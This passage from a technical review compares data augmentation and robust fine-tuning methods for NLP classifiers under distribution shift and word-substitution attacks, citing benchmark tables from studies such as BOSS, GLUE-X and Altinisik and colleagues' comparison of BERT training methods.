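Language models can also generate text for other tasks. In *Generative Data Augmentation using LLMs improves Distributional Robustness in Question Answering*, Ghosh Chowdhury and Chadha (2023) began with SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They took one question per passage and asked GPT-3.5 to write a new paragraph that answers it. A smaller model, trained on SQuAD, then wrote questions and answers about the new paragraph. A consistency filter removed unreliable pairs.

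Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on real examples, an equal number of generated examples, or both, and tested each model on passages from several sources.

| F1 | SQuAD | New Wikipedia passages | New York Times | Amazon reviews | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples | 90.4 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| Generated examples | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| Real and generated | 92.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 80.3 | 81.7 |

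When the model was trained only on generated examples, the gap between its SQuAD and Amazon scores shrank from 10.5 points to 7.1, and the gap between its SQuAD and Reddit scores from 10.3 to 6.8. Ghosh Chowdhury and Chadha interpret this as greater robustness but lower accuracy. However, SQuAD is also a new source for a model trained only on GPT-3.5's paragraphs, so its SQuAD score isn't a fair baseline for measuring a drop. The model also scored 7 to 11 points lower on every test, which few users would accept in return for a smaller gap.

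The mixture of real and generated examples scored highest on every test, but the gap between its SQuAD and Amazon scores widened to 12.4 points because it improved more on SQuAD. Absolute scores matter more to users, and on the shifted sources these rose by between 0.4 points (Amazon) and 2.5 points (New York Times). Part of the mixture's advantage may come from its size, since it had twice as many examples as either set alone. Adding twice as many generated examples as real ones changed the scores little further, with a rise to 80.9 on Amazon and a fall to 80.8 on Reddit.

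Two further tests bear on whether the new paragraphs mattered. When the smaller model wrote extra questions about existing passages, F1 fell to 85.7 on the New York Times and 77.4 on Amazon, below the scores with real examples alone. New questions about old passages seem to fit a model more closely to the source of those passages. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues' 20 rounds on ten passages did not help with other texts.

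In the other test, the paragraphs came from Wikipedia instead of GPT-3.5. The model reached 93.4 on SQuAD but only 76.4 on Amazon and 78.8 on Reddit, which suggests that GPT-3.5's paragraphs added useful variety. However, one of the published figures for the New York Times looks wrong, because F1 fell from 86.4 to 79.4 while the share of exactly correct answers rose from 76.1% to 78.1%.

### Fine-tuning a model that can already do the task

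Language models can now answer NLI questions from a prompt, so fine-tuning may take away robustness they already have. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki et al., 2025) studies models that customers can fine-tune only through the provider's service. These customers can't change the training method and pay for every example, so the experiments keep the training set at 10,000 SNLI pairs and replace up to 500 pairs per label.

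Each model wrote its own replacement examples before fine-tuning, except Command R, which used GPT-4o-mini's. The simple examples have a one-sentence premise, while the complex ones have a four-sentence premise and a hypothesis that depends on several parts of it. In the table, the hard tests include Adversarial NLI and WANLI's test set, and the easier ones include MNLI and FEVER-NLI. All scores for fine-tuned models are averages over five seeds.

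| Accuracy on other sources (%) | GPT-4o-mini, hard | GPT-4o-mini, easier | Gemini 2.0 Flash, hard | Gemini 2.0 Flash, easier | Command R, hard | Command R, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 64.8 | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 | – | – |
| SNLI only | 59.6 | 79.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| With simple generated pairs | 58.8 | 83.3 | 64.4 | 83.6 | 56.5 | 83.6 |
| With complex generated pairs | 60.9 | 82.2 | 68.7 | 83.5 | 58.2 | 83.8 |

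Fine-tuning raised accuracy on SNLI by 7 to 10 points but lowered it on the hard tests by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini. Simple generated pairs improved accuracy on the easier tests but reduced it on the hard ones. Complex pairs improved accuracy on both for two of the three models, but those models regained only about a quarter of the accuracy they had lost on the hard tests. A developer who cares mostly about difficult inputs from other sources would have done better not to fine-tune these models.

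On the hard tests, choosing better human-written pairs worked about as well as using complex generated ones. When Stacey and colleagues swapped in the SNLI pairs on which GPT-4o-mini was least certain, its accuracy rose to 61.1%, slightly higher than with the generated pairs. The gain became statistically significant only when they ran 20 seeds. On the easier tests, this selection raised accuracy by less than a point.

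Matching the topic of the generated text to the test made no difference. GPT-4o-mini scored 87.8% on MNLI's matched genres after training on generated pairs from those genres, and 87.9% with pairs from other domains. Generated pairs may therefore help even when the domain of future data is unknown. The benefit depended on how narrow the original data were. When the broader MNLI replaced SNLI as the training set, generated pairs improved scores only on the hard tests.

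### Adding a model's own inferences

A model can fail after fine-tuning even when the training set contains all the information it needs. For example, a model fine-tuned on the statement that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film may be unable to name the film's director, though it usually can when the statement is in its prompt.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used this difference by prompting a language model to infer what follows from the training set and adding its inferences to the fine-tuning data. In the local version, the model is given one sentence and writes rephrasings and reversals of it, such as "glon are less dangerous than femp" from "femp are more dangerous than glon". In the global version, the model is given the whole training set and connects one document with the others.

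Most of the tests use invented words such as "femp", so the fine-tuned model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, couldn't know the answers from pre-training. On a set of fictional celebrities, the model got almost no reversals right after ordinary fine-tuning, because it always preferred names that had been answers during training. Adding the model's own inferences to the training set raised accuracy to nearly 100%, about as high as with the whole training set in the prompt. Accuracy on syllogisms also improved.

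In the harder test, the training set gives only one fact about certain categories, the larger category each belongs to, and the model must infer everything else from that. Accuracy on this test remained low even with augmentation. The prompt for local inferences also includes a worked example of a reversal, so the large gains on reversals are for a kind of inference the researchers had specifically requested. They tested only one family of models.

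This method gives the model new forms in which to use the facts it already has, but adds no new facts. It is suited to shifts in which the questions change but the underlying knowledge stays the same. The model can't learn from it what text from a new source will look like.

### Does more variety make generated data better?

Generated text tends to be repetitive, and some methods are designed to make it more varied. In *Diversity-Oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to write paraphrases that differ as much as possible from the original. They took five paraphrases of a sentence and trained the model to favour the one whose vector was farthest from the original's over the one whose vector was nearest. They paraphrased only the most informative training examples and kept the paraphrases farthest from the originals.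 According to another language model, 97% of the paraphrases kept the original meaning and label.

They report that this raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 10.52% over 12 datasets, each cut to 1,200 examples. That gain is relative. In percentage points, the average gain was 6.0, compared with 3.9 for EDA. Nearly half of the total gain comes from MNLI and a dataset of medical symptoms. On MNLI, BERT scored only 42.8% without augmentation, far below the 62.5% that Longpre and colleagues got with 2,000 examples. The 42.8% baseline may have had too little training, in which case the extra examples would have helped partly by adding training steps. All 12 tests are in-distribution, so the experiment doesn't directly test robustness to distribution shift.

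Variety is also a poor guide to which generator to use. *RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) used six language models to generate training data for three tasks in 11 languages. Choosing the generator with the most varied word pairs found the best one in 15% of cases, no better than picking at random. Choosing by average distance between examples found it in 21%. A better method was to train a classifier on each generator's data, test it on the data from the other five, and choose the generator whose classifier had the highest average score. This found the best one in 61% of cases and needed no human-labelled test set.

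The amount of real data may matter more than any of these choices. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) describes experiments in which adding 100 generated examples to 100 real ones raised a classifier's score by 3 to 26 points. With 1,000 real examples, the gain was below 5 points or absent. The paper also compares costs for SST-2, where labelling 3,000 sentences by hand cost $221 to $300 and gave 88% accuracy, while 6,000 examples from GPT-3 cost about $29 and gave 76%. A systematic review, *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025), concludes that generated data can nearly replace real data on tasks where people agree about the labels, but not on highly subjective ones.

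### Wrong labels, lost exceptions and leaked tests

Difficult examples are the most useful for robustness, but they are also the most likely to have wrong labels. In the study by Stacey and colleagues, one author checked 50 examples from each method. The labels were wrong for 4% of the original SNLI pairs and the simple generated pairs, 12% of the complex generated pairs, 24% of the SNLI pairs that left the model uncertain, and 54% of the SNLI pairs that it had misclassified. Training on the misclassified pairs did not improve results on the hard tests.

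To remove doubtful labels, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini label each generated pair eight times and kept only the pairs on which all eight answers agreed. When the generated pairs were complex, this filter raised scores on the hard tests by 2.3 points. It can't catch errors that the model makes every time, though human reviewers might. Stronger models would probably make fewer such errors.

Generated text can also amplify social biases and differ from human language, according to studies cited in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026). The paper also cites work on model collapse, in which models trained on generated text gradually lose the ability to represent rare events. This is a particular concern for robustness because the examples that contradict a shortcut are rare by definition. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that using several generators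 reduces this loss. WANLI counters it by starting from unusual examples.

Finally, a generator's pre-training data may have included the test set. A generator trained on HANS or Adversarial NLI can write examples that resemble them, and the fine-tuned model's score will then rise without any broader improvement. WANLI's filter removes copies of the pairs in the prompt, but not pairs copied from a test set. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their closed-source models may have been trained on some of the tests. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented words, and Gemini scored near chance on their tests before it was given the training data.

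### Rewriting the input instead

A developer who can't retrain a classifier can rewrite its inputs instead. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) used a seven-billion-parameter language model to rewrite each test input four times in the style of 16 training examples, then combined the classifier's predictions for the original and the rewrites. On shifted data for sentiment, toxicity and news topics, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points for BERT and 2.7 for T5, but lowered it by 0.7 for Falcon, a larger model that answered from a prompt. Rewriting only the inputs on which BERT was uncertain cut the number of rewritten inputs by an average of 58% and kept most of the gain on sentiment and toxicity. The method still adds cost and delay for every input it rewrites, and it doesn't suit tasks where the answer must be quoted exactly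 from the text. Sometimes it is simpler to give the whole task to the language model, which scored 71.8% on toxicity by itself, compared with 61.1% for BERT with the rewrites.

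## Which methods win when they are tested under the same conditions?

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own method on models, attacks and test sets they chose themselves, and those choices can reverse a result. For example, Yoo and Qi's A2T training cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDb from 85.0% to 66.0%. When Altinisik and colleagues repeated the training with the published settings, TextFooler's success rate rose from 80.6% to 86.5%. A few studies have run several methods through the same tests, which allows a fairer ranking.

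### Seven ways to train BERT, four ways to attack it

Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for sentiment on either MR's single sentences or IMDb's long reviews, once in the standard way and once with each of seven methods. Two methods, SSMBA and back-translation, add reworded copies of the training text before fine-tuning starts. Three add examples produced by word-substitution attacks on the current model: A2T, a version of A2T that takes replacements from a masked language model, and BERT-Attack. The last two perturb embeddings, using three gradient steps per update. Projected gradient training keeps the correct label for the perturbed text, as FreeLB does, while smoothness training penalises any change in the prediction, as SMART does.

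They attacked every model with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO, an attack that improves a whole group of altered texts at once. They also measured accuracy on Yelp and recorded how long four epochs of training took.

| Training of BERT | Average attack success, MR (%) | Average attack success, IMDb (%) | MR model on Yelp (% correct) | IMDb model on Yelp (% correct) | Minutes, MR | Minutes, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
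| Standard | 62.0 | 63.8 | 87.1 | 91.2 | 38 | 79 |
| SSMBA | 60.3 | 61.0 | 87.7 | 91.2 | 46 | 113 |
| Back-translation | 56.5 | 41.6 | 87.8 | 91.5 | 66 | 211 |
| A2T | 56.1 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 449 | 1,601 |
| A2T, masked-model words | 57.2 | 49.2 | 81.8 | 89.2 | 505 | 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.1 | 52.6 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 462 | 1,495 |
| Smoothness training | 61.5 | 71.4 | 81.8 | 92.1 | 64 | 163 |
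| Projected gradient | 60.5 | 66.2 | 88.2 | 92.1 | 69 | 158 |

The paper concludes that training on word substitutions protects best against attacks and that perturbing embeddings generalises best. But back-translation, which isn't modelled on any attack, had by far the lowest attack success rate on IMDb and came within half a point of the best methods on MR. Altinisik and colleagues think that long reviews, such as IMDb's, make it easier to produce good and varied translations.

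Longpre and colleagues found that back-translation barely improved the accuracy of most pre-trained models. Here too, it changed accuracy on unaltered IMDb and MR text by at most 0.3 points. A method can apparently make a model harder to attack while barely changing its accuracy on ordinary text.

The averages also hide large differences between attacks. On MR, projected gradient training cut the A2T attack's success rate from 33.8% to 20.9%, more than training on A2T's own examples did (27.6%). On IMDb, however, TextFooler's success rate against the same method rose from 80.6% to 94.7%, and PSO's from 46.4% to 66.2%. A2T is the only one of the four attacks that uses the model's gradients to decide which words to replace. Training with embedding perturbations tends to flatten those gradients, so A2T may have picked worse words to replace. A2T also keeps its texts closer to the original, which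 could also explain its lower success rate. Either way, testing only against A2T would have badly overstated the method's robustness.

Each score seems to come from a single training run, so the gaps of about a point between the four best methods on MR mean little.

### Which versions still work on Yelp?

Training on substitutions made BERT worse on reviews from a new source. Models trained on MR lost 3 to 7 points on Yelp, and those trained on IMDb lost 1 or 2. Altinisik and colleagues blame substitutions that change a text's meaning but not its label. SSMBA and back-translation take the whole sentence into account, so they should change the meaning less often. Neither lowered the Yelp score by more than 0.1 points.

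Projected gradient training was the only method that raised accuracy in all four tests (MR, IMDb and both transfers to Yelp), by 0.3 to 1.3 points. On Yelp, smoothness training raised accuracy by 0.9 points for models trained on IMDb but lowered it by 5.3 points for models trained on MR. That drop could come from one bad run, but Kim and colleagues' tests give some support for a real difference between the two methods. In those tests, SMART, which uses a penalty similar to smoothness training's, slightly lowered accuracy on shifted sources, while FreeLB slightly raised it.

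A regression with a single weight θ shows how the two objectives can diverge. Ordinary least squares gives θ = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ². If every input shifts by a fixed amount δ, the solutions become

smoothness: θ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ (xᵢ² + δ²)

projected gradient: θ = Σ (2xᵢyᵢ + yᵢδ) / Σ (xᵢ² + (xᵢ + δ)²)

In the smoothness version, the penalty on each point is θ²δ². This penalty does not depend on the label, so it always pulls θ towards zero, which weakens useful features along with useless ones. For example, the right slope for the points (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) is 0.5. When δ is 0.5, smoothness training gives a slope of 0.40 and the label-based method gives 0.44.

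The toy model is only a rough guide to BERT. In simulations with noisier data, smoothness training recovered the slope more accurately than projected gradient training, but with BERT it was less accurate in all four tests.

To explain the better accuracy, Altinisik and colleagues looked for neurons that specialise in one part of speech. They fine-tuned BERT to tag words, found the neurons most closely associated with each tag, and checked how many of the words that most strongly activated those neurons had that tag. For adjectives, the share rose from 2 of 15 words with standard training to 6 of 10 with projected gradient training. It rose for six of the eight tags listed but fell for the other two, including from 5 of 5 to none for past-tense verbs. These models were also trained on tagging rather than sentiment, so the experiment does little to explain why accuracy rose on Yelp.

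### What does each family cost to train?

In the same comparison, training with reworded copies took 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as standard fine-tuning, training with perturbed embeddings took 1.7 to 2.1 times as long, and training with word substitutions took 12 to 20 times as long. Altinisik and colleagues write that copies made in advance are the fastest option, but on IMDb back-translation took longer than either embedding method. It was still faster and more effective there than the best substitution method. Back-translation lowered average attack success by 22 points and took 2.7 times as long as standard fine-tuning, while the best substitution method lowered it by 15 points and took 19 times as long.

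The gap widens when developers train more than once, because they can reuse translated copies in every later run but must rerun attacks on the current model whenever they change the learning rate or seed. How much attacks slow training also depends heavily on the type of attack and the number of examples. In Hauser and colleagues' experiments, generating new attack examples during training took over 500 times as long as ordinary training on AG News.

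This comparison doesn't include other families of methods. Cutoff needs about as much compute as the less demanding methods here, inverted sentences add almost none, and human edits mainly take workers' time.

### Hidden words on the same tests as perturbed embeddings

Kim and colleagues compared their own method, ROAST, with methods that hide part of the input, which Altinisik and colleagues did not test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with three seeds per method and tuned each method's settings separately. The table gives changes from ordinary fine-tuning, in percentage points, on their shifted and adversarial test sets.

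| Method | Sentiment, shifted | Sentiment, adversarial | Entailment, shifted | Entailment, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping input words | −1.8 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +3.9 |
| HiddenCut | −0.7 | +4.0 | −0.5 | +1.8 |
| FreeLB | +0.2 | +3.8 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| SMART | −0.3 | +3.8 | −1.0 | +3.7 |
| RIFT | −2.2 | +4.4 | −2.0 | +4.7 |
| Penalty for leaving the pre-trained weights | +0.4 | +4.6 | +0.7 | +0.4 |

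Both ways of hiding input helped on adversarial examples and hurt on text from other sources. This fits HiddenCut's own out-of-distribution results. It gained on five sets of edited or deliberately difficult examples, but those tests included no ordinary change of domain. On entailment there seems to be a trade-off, because the methods in the table that gained more on adversarial examples lost more on shifted ones, with no exceptions. Other methods in the paper follow this pattern only loosely.

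The method in the last row uses no augmentation, yet on sentiment it did at least as well as every augmentation method in the table on both kinds of test. Some of the gain that all six methods show on the adversarial test may also come from a weak baseline, since ordinary fine-tuning varied by about two points between seeds there.

Rankings based on a single summary score can be misleading. In Kim and colleagues' average over five measures, dropping words widened the gap to a perfect score on entailment by 8.15%. This widening came entirely from one measure, the detection of unrelated texts. On the other four, dropping words closed about 3% of the gap on average.

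### Harder shifts, and how old and new accuracy are related

A comparison can't separate good methods from bad ones if the distribution shift it tests is too easy. Altinisik and colleagues' standard BERT, trained on MR, scored 85.3% on MR and 87.1% on Yelp. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that such mild shifts are common in the field. For each of the five tasks in their benchmark, BOSS, they chose one large, varied training dataset and three test datasets that had to differ clearly from it and be difficult for models.

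These shifts are much harder. A T5 model (a pre-trained network that gives its answers as text) scored 90.9% on the Amazon reviews it was trained on, but 47.4% to 75.2% on the three other sentiment sets. Natural changes of source account for only part of the difficulty, because at least four of the fifteen test sets, including Adversarial NLI, contain examples that people wrote or altered to fool models.

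Yuan and colleagues compared weaker and stronger models to see how accuracy on the training source relates to accuracy elsewhere. They found three patterns:

- **A straight line.** Each gain on the training source brings a steady gain on the new one.
- **A line with a bend.** Accuracy on the new source rises slowly at first and much faster after a turning point. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts first and the task itself later.
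- **A V shape, mostly in NLI.** Accuracy on the new source falls as models get better at MNLI, then recovers. Models of middling ability may be best at exploiting word overlap, while stronger ones learn to look past it.

Tu and colleagues found that BERT kept improving on HANS long after its accuracy on MNLI levelled off, which is consistent with both the bend and the V.

One pair of datasets follows none of the patterns. Models that do better on Civil Comments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, do worse on AdvCivil, an adversarial version of it. Yuan and colleagues think stronger models rely more on spurious correlations that are absent from AdvCivil.

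### Plain fine-tuning against five alternatives

On BOSS, Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with EDA, FreeLB and three methods that don't alter the text. Focal loss gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly, label smoothing trains on slightly less certain labels, and an ensemble uses a second model to learn the shortcuts. The team used T5 for four of the tasks and DeBERTa for named-entity recognition.

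The table averages results across the three shifted test sets for each task, using figures from the first version of the paper (June 2023). The last two columns are for text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model that was given a few solved examples in its prompt.

| Task (training set) | Fine-tuned, same source | Fine-tuned, shifted | FreeLB, shifted | Prompted model, same source | Prompted model, shifted |
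|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Amazon) | 90.9 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity (Civil Comments) | 87.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| NLI (MNLI) | 89.4 | 45.5 | 46.9 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Names (Few-NERD) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Questions (SQuAD) | 93.1 | 50.8 | 51.9 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning is hard to beat, and that only FreeLB helped on more than half of the datasets. That holds when all 20 datasets are counted, with FreeLB beating plain fine-tuning on 13 and the next-best methods doing so on 9. On the 15 shifted datasets alone, FreeLB beat it on 9, compared with 8 for focal loss and 7 for label smoothing, so FreeLB's lead there is small.

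FreeLB's average gain over those 15 sets is 0.9 points, and almost half of it comes from AdvCivil. Four pairs of T5 scores in the paper suggest a different explanation for that gain. As accuracy on Civil Comments falls from 88.6% to 87.2%, 86.3% and 85.6%, accuracy on AdvCivil rises from 50.7% to 57.5%, 60.8% and 63.6%. The last pair is FreeLB's. Its gain is about what the trend predicts for any model that does slightly worse on the training source, with or without perturbations. (The ensemble did badly on both sets and doesn't fit the trend.)

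The baseline scores 88.6% and 50.7% in one table but 87.2% and 57.5% in another, although both tables are supposed to describe the same baseline. The seven-point discrepancy on AdvCivil is larger than any gain FreeLB made. The first version also lists T5-base as the model used, although its sentiment baseline matches its figures for T5-large.

EDA's results are even less reliable. All four of its toxicity scores match the baseline's to the second decimal place, almost certainly because of a copying error. Something probably went wrong in the MNLI run too, because accuracy on MNLI itself fell from 89.4% to 65.6% with EDA, while Ng and colleagues' RoBERTa lost only about a point with EDA on the same task. The same run's nine-point gain on a set of legal contracts, to 46.25%, may only reflect a bias toward one label. Two prompted models that weren't fine-tuned on the task both scored exactly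 46.29% there, probably by giving the same answer nearly every time.

The abstract of the final version, from October 2023, still reports that none of the five methods significantly improved on plain fine-tuning. However, the first version's EDA figures are too doubtful to show that EDA does harm.

### Does a better model help more than a better method?

On four of the five BOSS tasks, the prompted model beat the fine-tuned ones on shifted data by 5 to 16 points, far more than FreeLB added. It did worse on the fifth task, finding names, and on all five tasks when the test data came from the training source. Yuan and colleagues recommended fine-tuning when there are enough examples from the right source, and prompting a large model otherwise. The solved examples in the prompt usually worked better when they came from the original training set than from the shifted dataset, except in question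 answering.

Some of the prompted model's lead may come from having seen the test data during pre-training. Yuan and colleagues point out that nobody outside the developer knows which test sets were in the pre-training data, and that only text written after the data were collected is certain to be new. Later studies have the same problem. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) states as an assumption that its test sets are out-of-distribution for the models it studies.

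The prompted models of 2023 are long out of date, but the drops in performance that Stacey and colleagues saw on hard NLI tests after fine-tuning newer models support the same conclusion. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning, so memorised test sets are less likely to explain the difference.

The choice of model also matters among models that take little compute to fine-tune. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned 19 models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources, including HANS.

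| Model | Parameters (millions) | GLUE | Other sources | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 334 | 89.2 | 74.6 | 16.3 |
| T5-large | 738 | 87.7 | 72.8 | 17.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 87.8 | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 85.3 | 68.7 | 19.4 |
| GPT2-large | 774 | 83.6 | 66.5 | 20.5 |
| BERT-large | 335 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 21.0 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 | 82.6 | 65.3 | 20.9 |
| ELECTRA-small | 13 | 81.5 | 65.1 | 20.2 |
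| BERT-base | 109 | 82.1 | 64.1 | 21.9 |

Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base, a model of nearly the same size, adds 4.6 points on data from other sources, and replacing it with ELECTRA-large adds 10.5. These gains are much larger than FreeLB's 0.9 points, though the comparison is loose because they come from a different benchmark. A developer still using BERT should probably change the model before trying any augmentation.

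No model was best on every task. Human scores fell by a relative 7.8% on unfamiliar data, less than any model's, though Yang and colleagues were still adjusting the human scores on three tasks.

Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size, though size matters too: the large version of ELECTRA scores almost ten points higher than the small one on data from other sources. Their differences in architecture also include differences in pre-training. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are nearly the same network, but RoBERTa was pre-trained much more thoroughly and scored 5.8 points higher on other sources. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' suggestion that pre-training already provides much of the benefit of simple augmentation.

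The only robustness methods in GLUE-X are ways of fine-tuning, not data augmentation. Training just the final classification layer of RoBERTa-base on MNLI gave low accuracy on both old and new sources. Training that layer first and then the whole network worked slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues found this two-step method about as good as ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data, with gains of 0.1 and 0.4 points.

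Yang and colleagues also checked whether the models based their sentiment predictions on the words that people marked as important. Of the 19 models, RoBERTa-large had the least overlap with people's choices but ranked third in accuracy on new sources. ELECTRA's small and large versions had almost the same overlap but very different accuracies. A model can evidently do well on new sources without relying on the words that people consider important.

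### Where the comparisons leave gaps

Together, these studies test attack examples, perturbed embeddings, reworded copies and hidden words, but no single study tests all four. None tests inverted sentences, human edits or examples written by a language model, so they can't show whether a few hundred inverted sentences would improve performance on HANS more than FreeLB or HiddenCut would. Testing this would take few resources.

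They also lack a size-matched baseline. Altinisik and colleagues' back-translated set contains more text than the original, and nobody trained standard BERT on an equal number of additional ordinary reviews. In the research on human edits, adding this control removed most of the apparent advantage on NLI.

These studies fine-tuned models that are small by current standards. The largest has three billion parameters, and most have well under one billion. Altinisik and colleagues say they used BERT-small because the attacks require so much computation. They expect their ranking to hold for larger models but did not test this.

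Recent comparisons on larger models, such as the 2026 tests of altered instructions for code models, mostly stay within one family. Other recent work evaluates finished models without fine-tuning them, so it doesn't test augmentation. In 2025, Kumar and Mishra still listed BOSS among the notable benchmarks for distribution shift. Deniz and colleagues test shift with 9,592 sentences based on SST-2 and reworded in other styles, for example by changing "do" to "doth". A model trained on much of the web has probably encountered plenty of archaic English, so it is unclear how new these sentences are to it.

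None of the studies tests attacks on text from a new source, either. Altinisik and colleagues measured attack success on MR and IMDb but only accuracy on Yelp, although a deployed classifier might face attacks and unfamiliar text at once. Kumar and Mishra describe OODRobustBench, a benchmark that tests image models under both conditions. Resistance to attacks fell sharply on shifted images, but the models that were most resistant on familiar images also tended to be most resistant on shifted ones.
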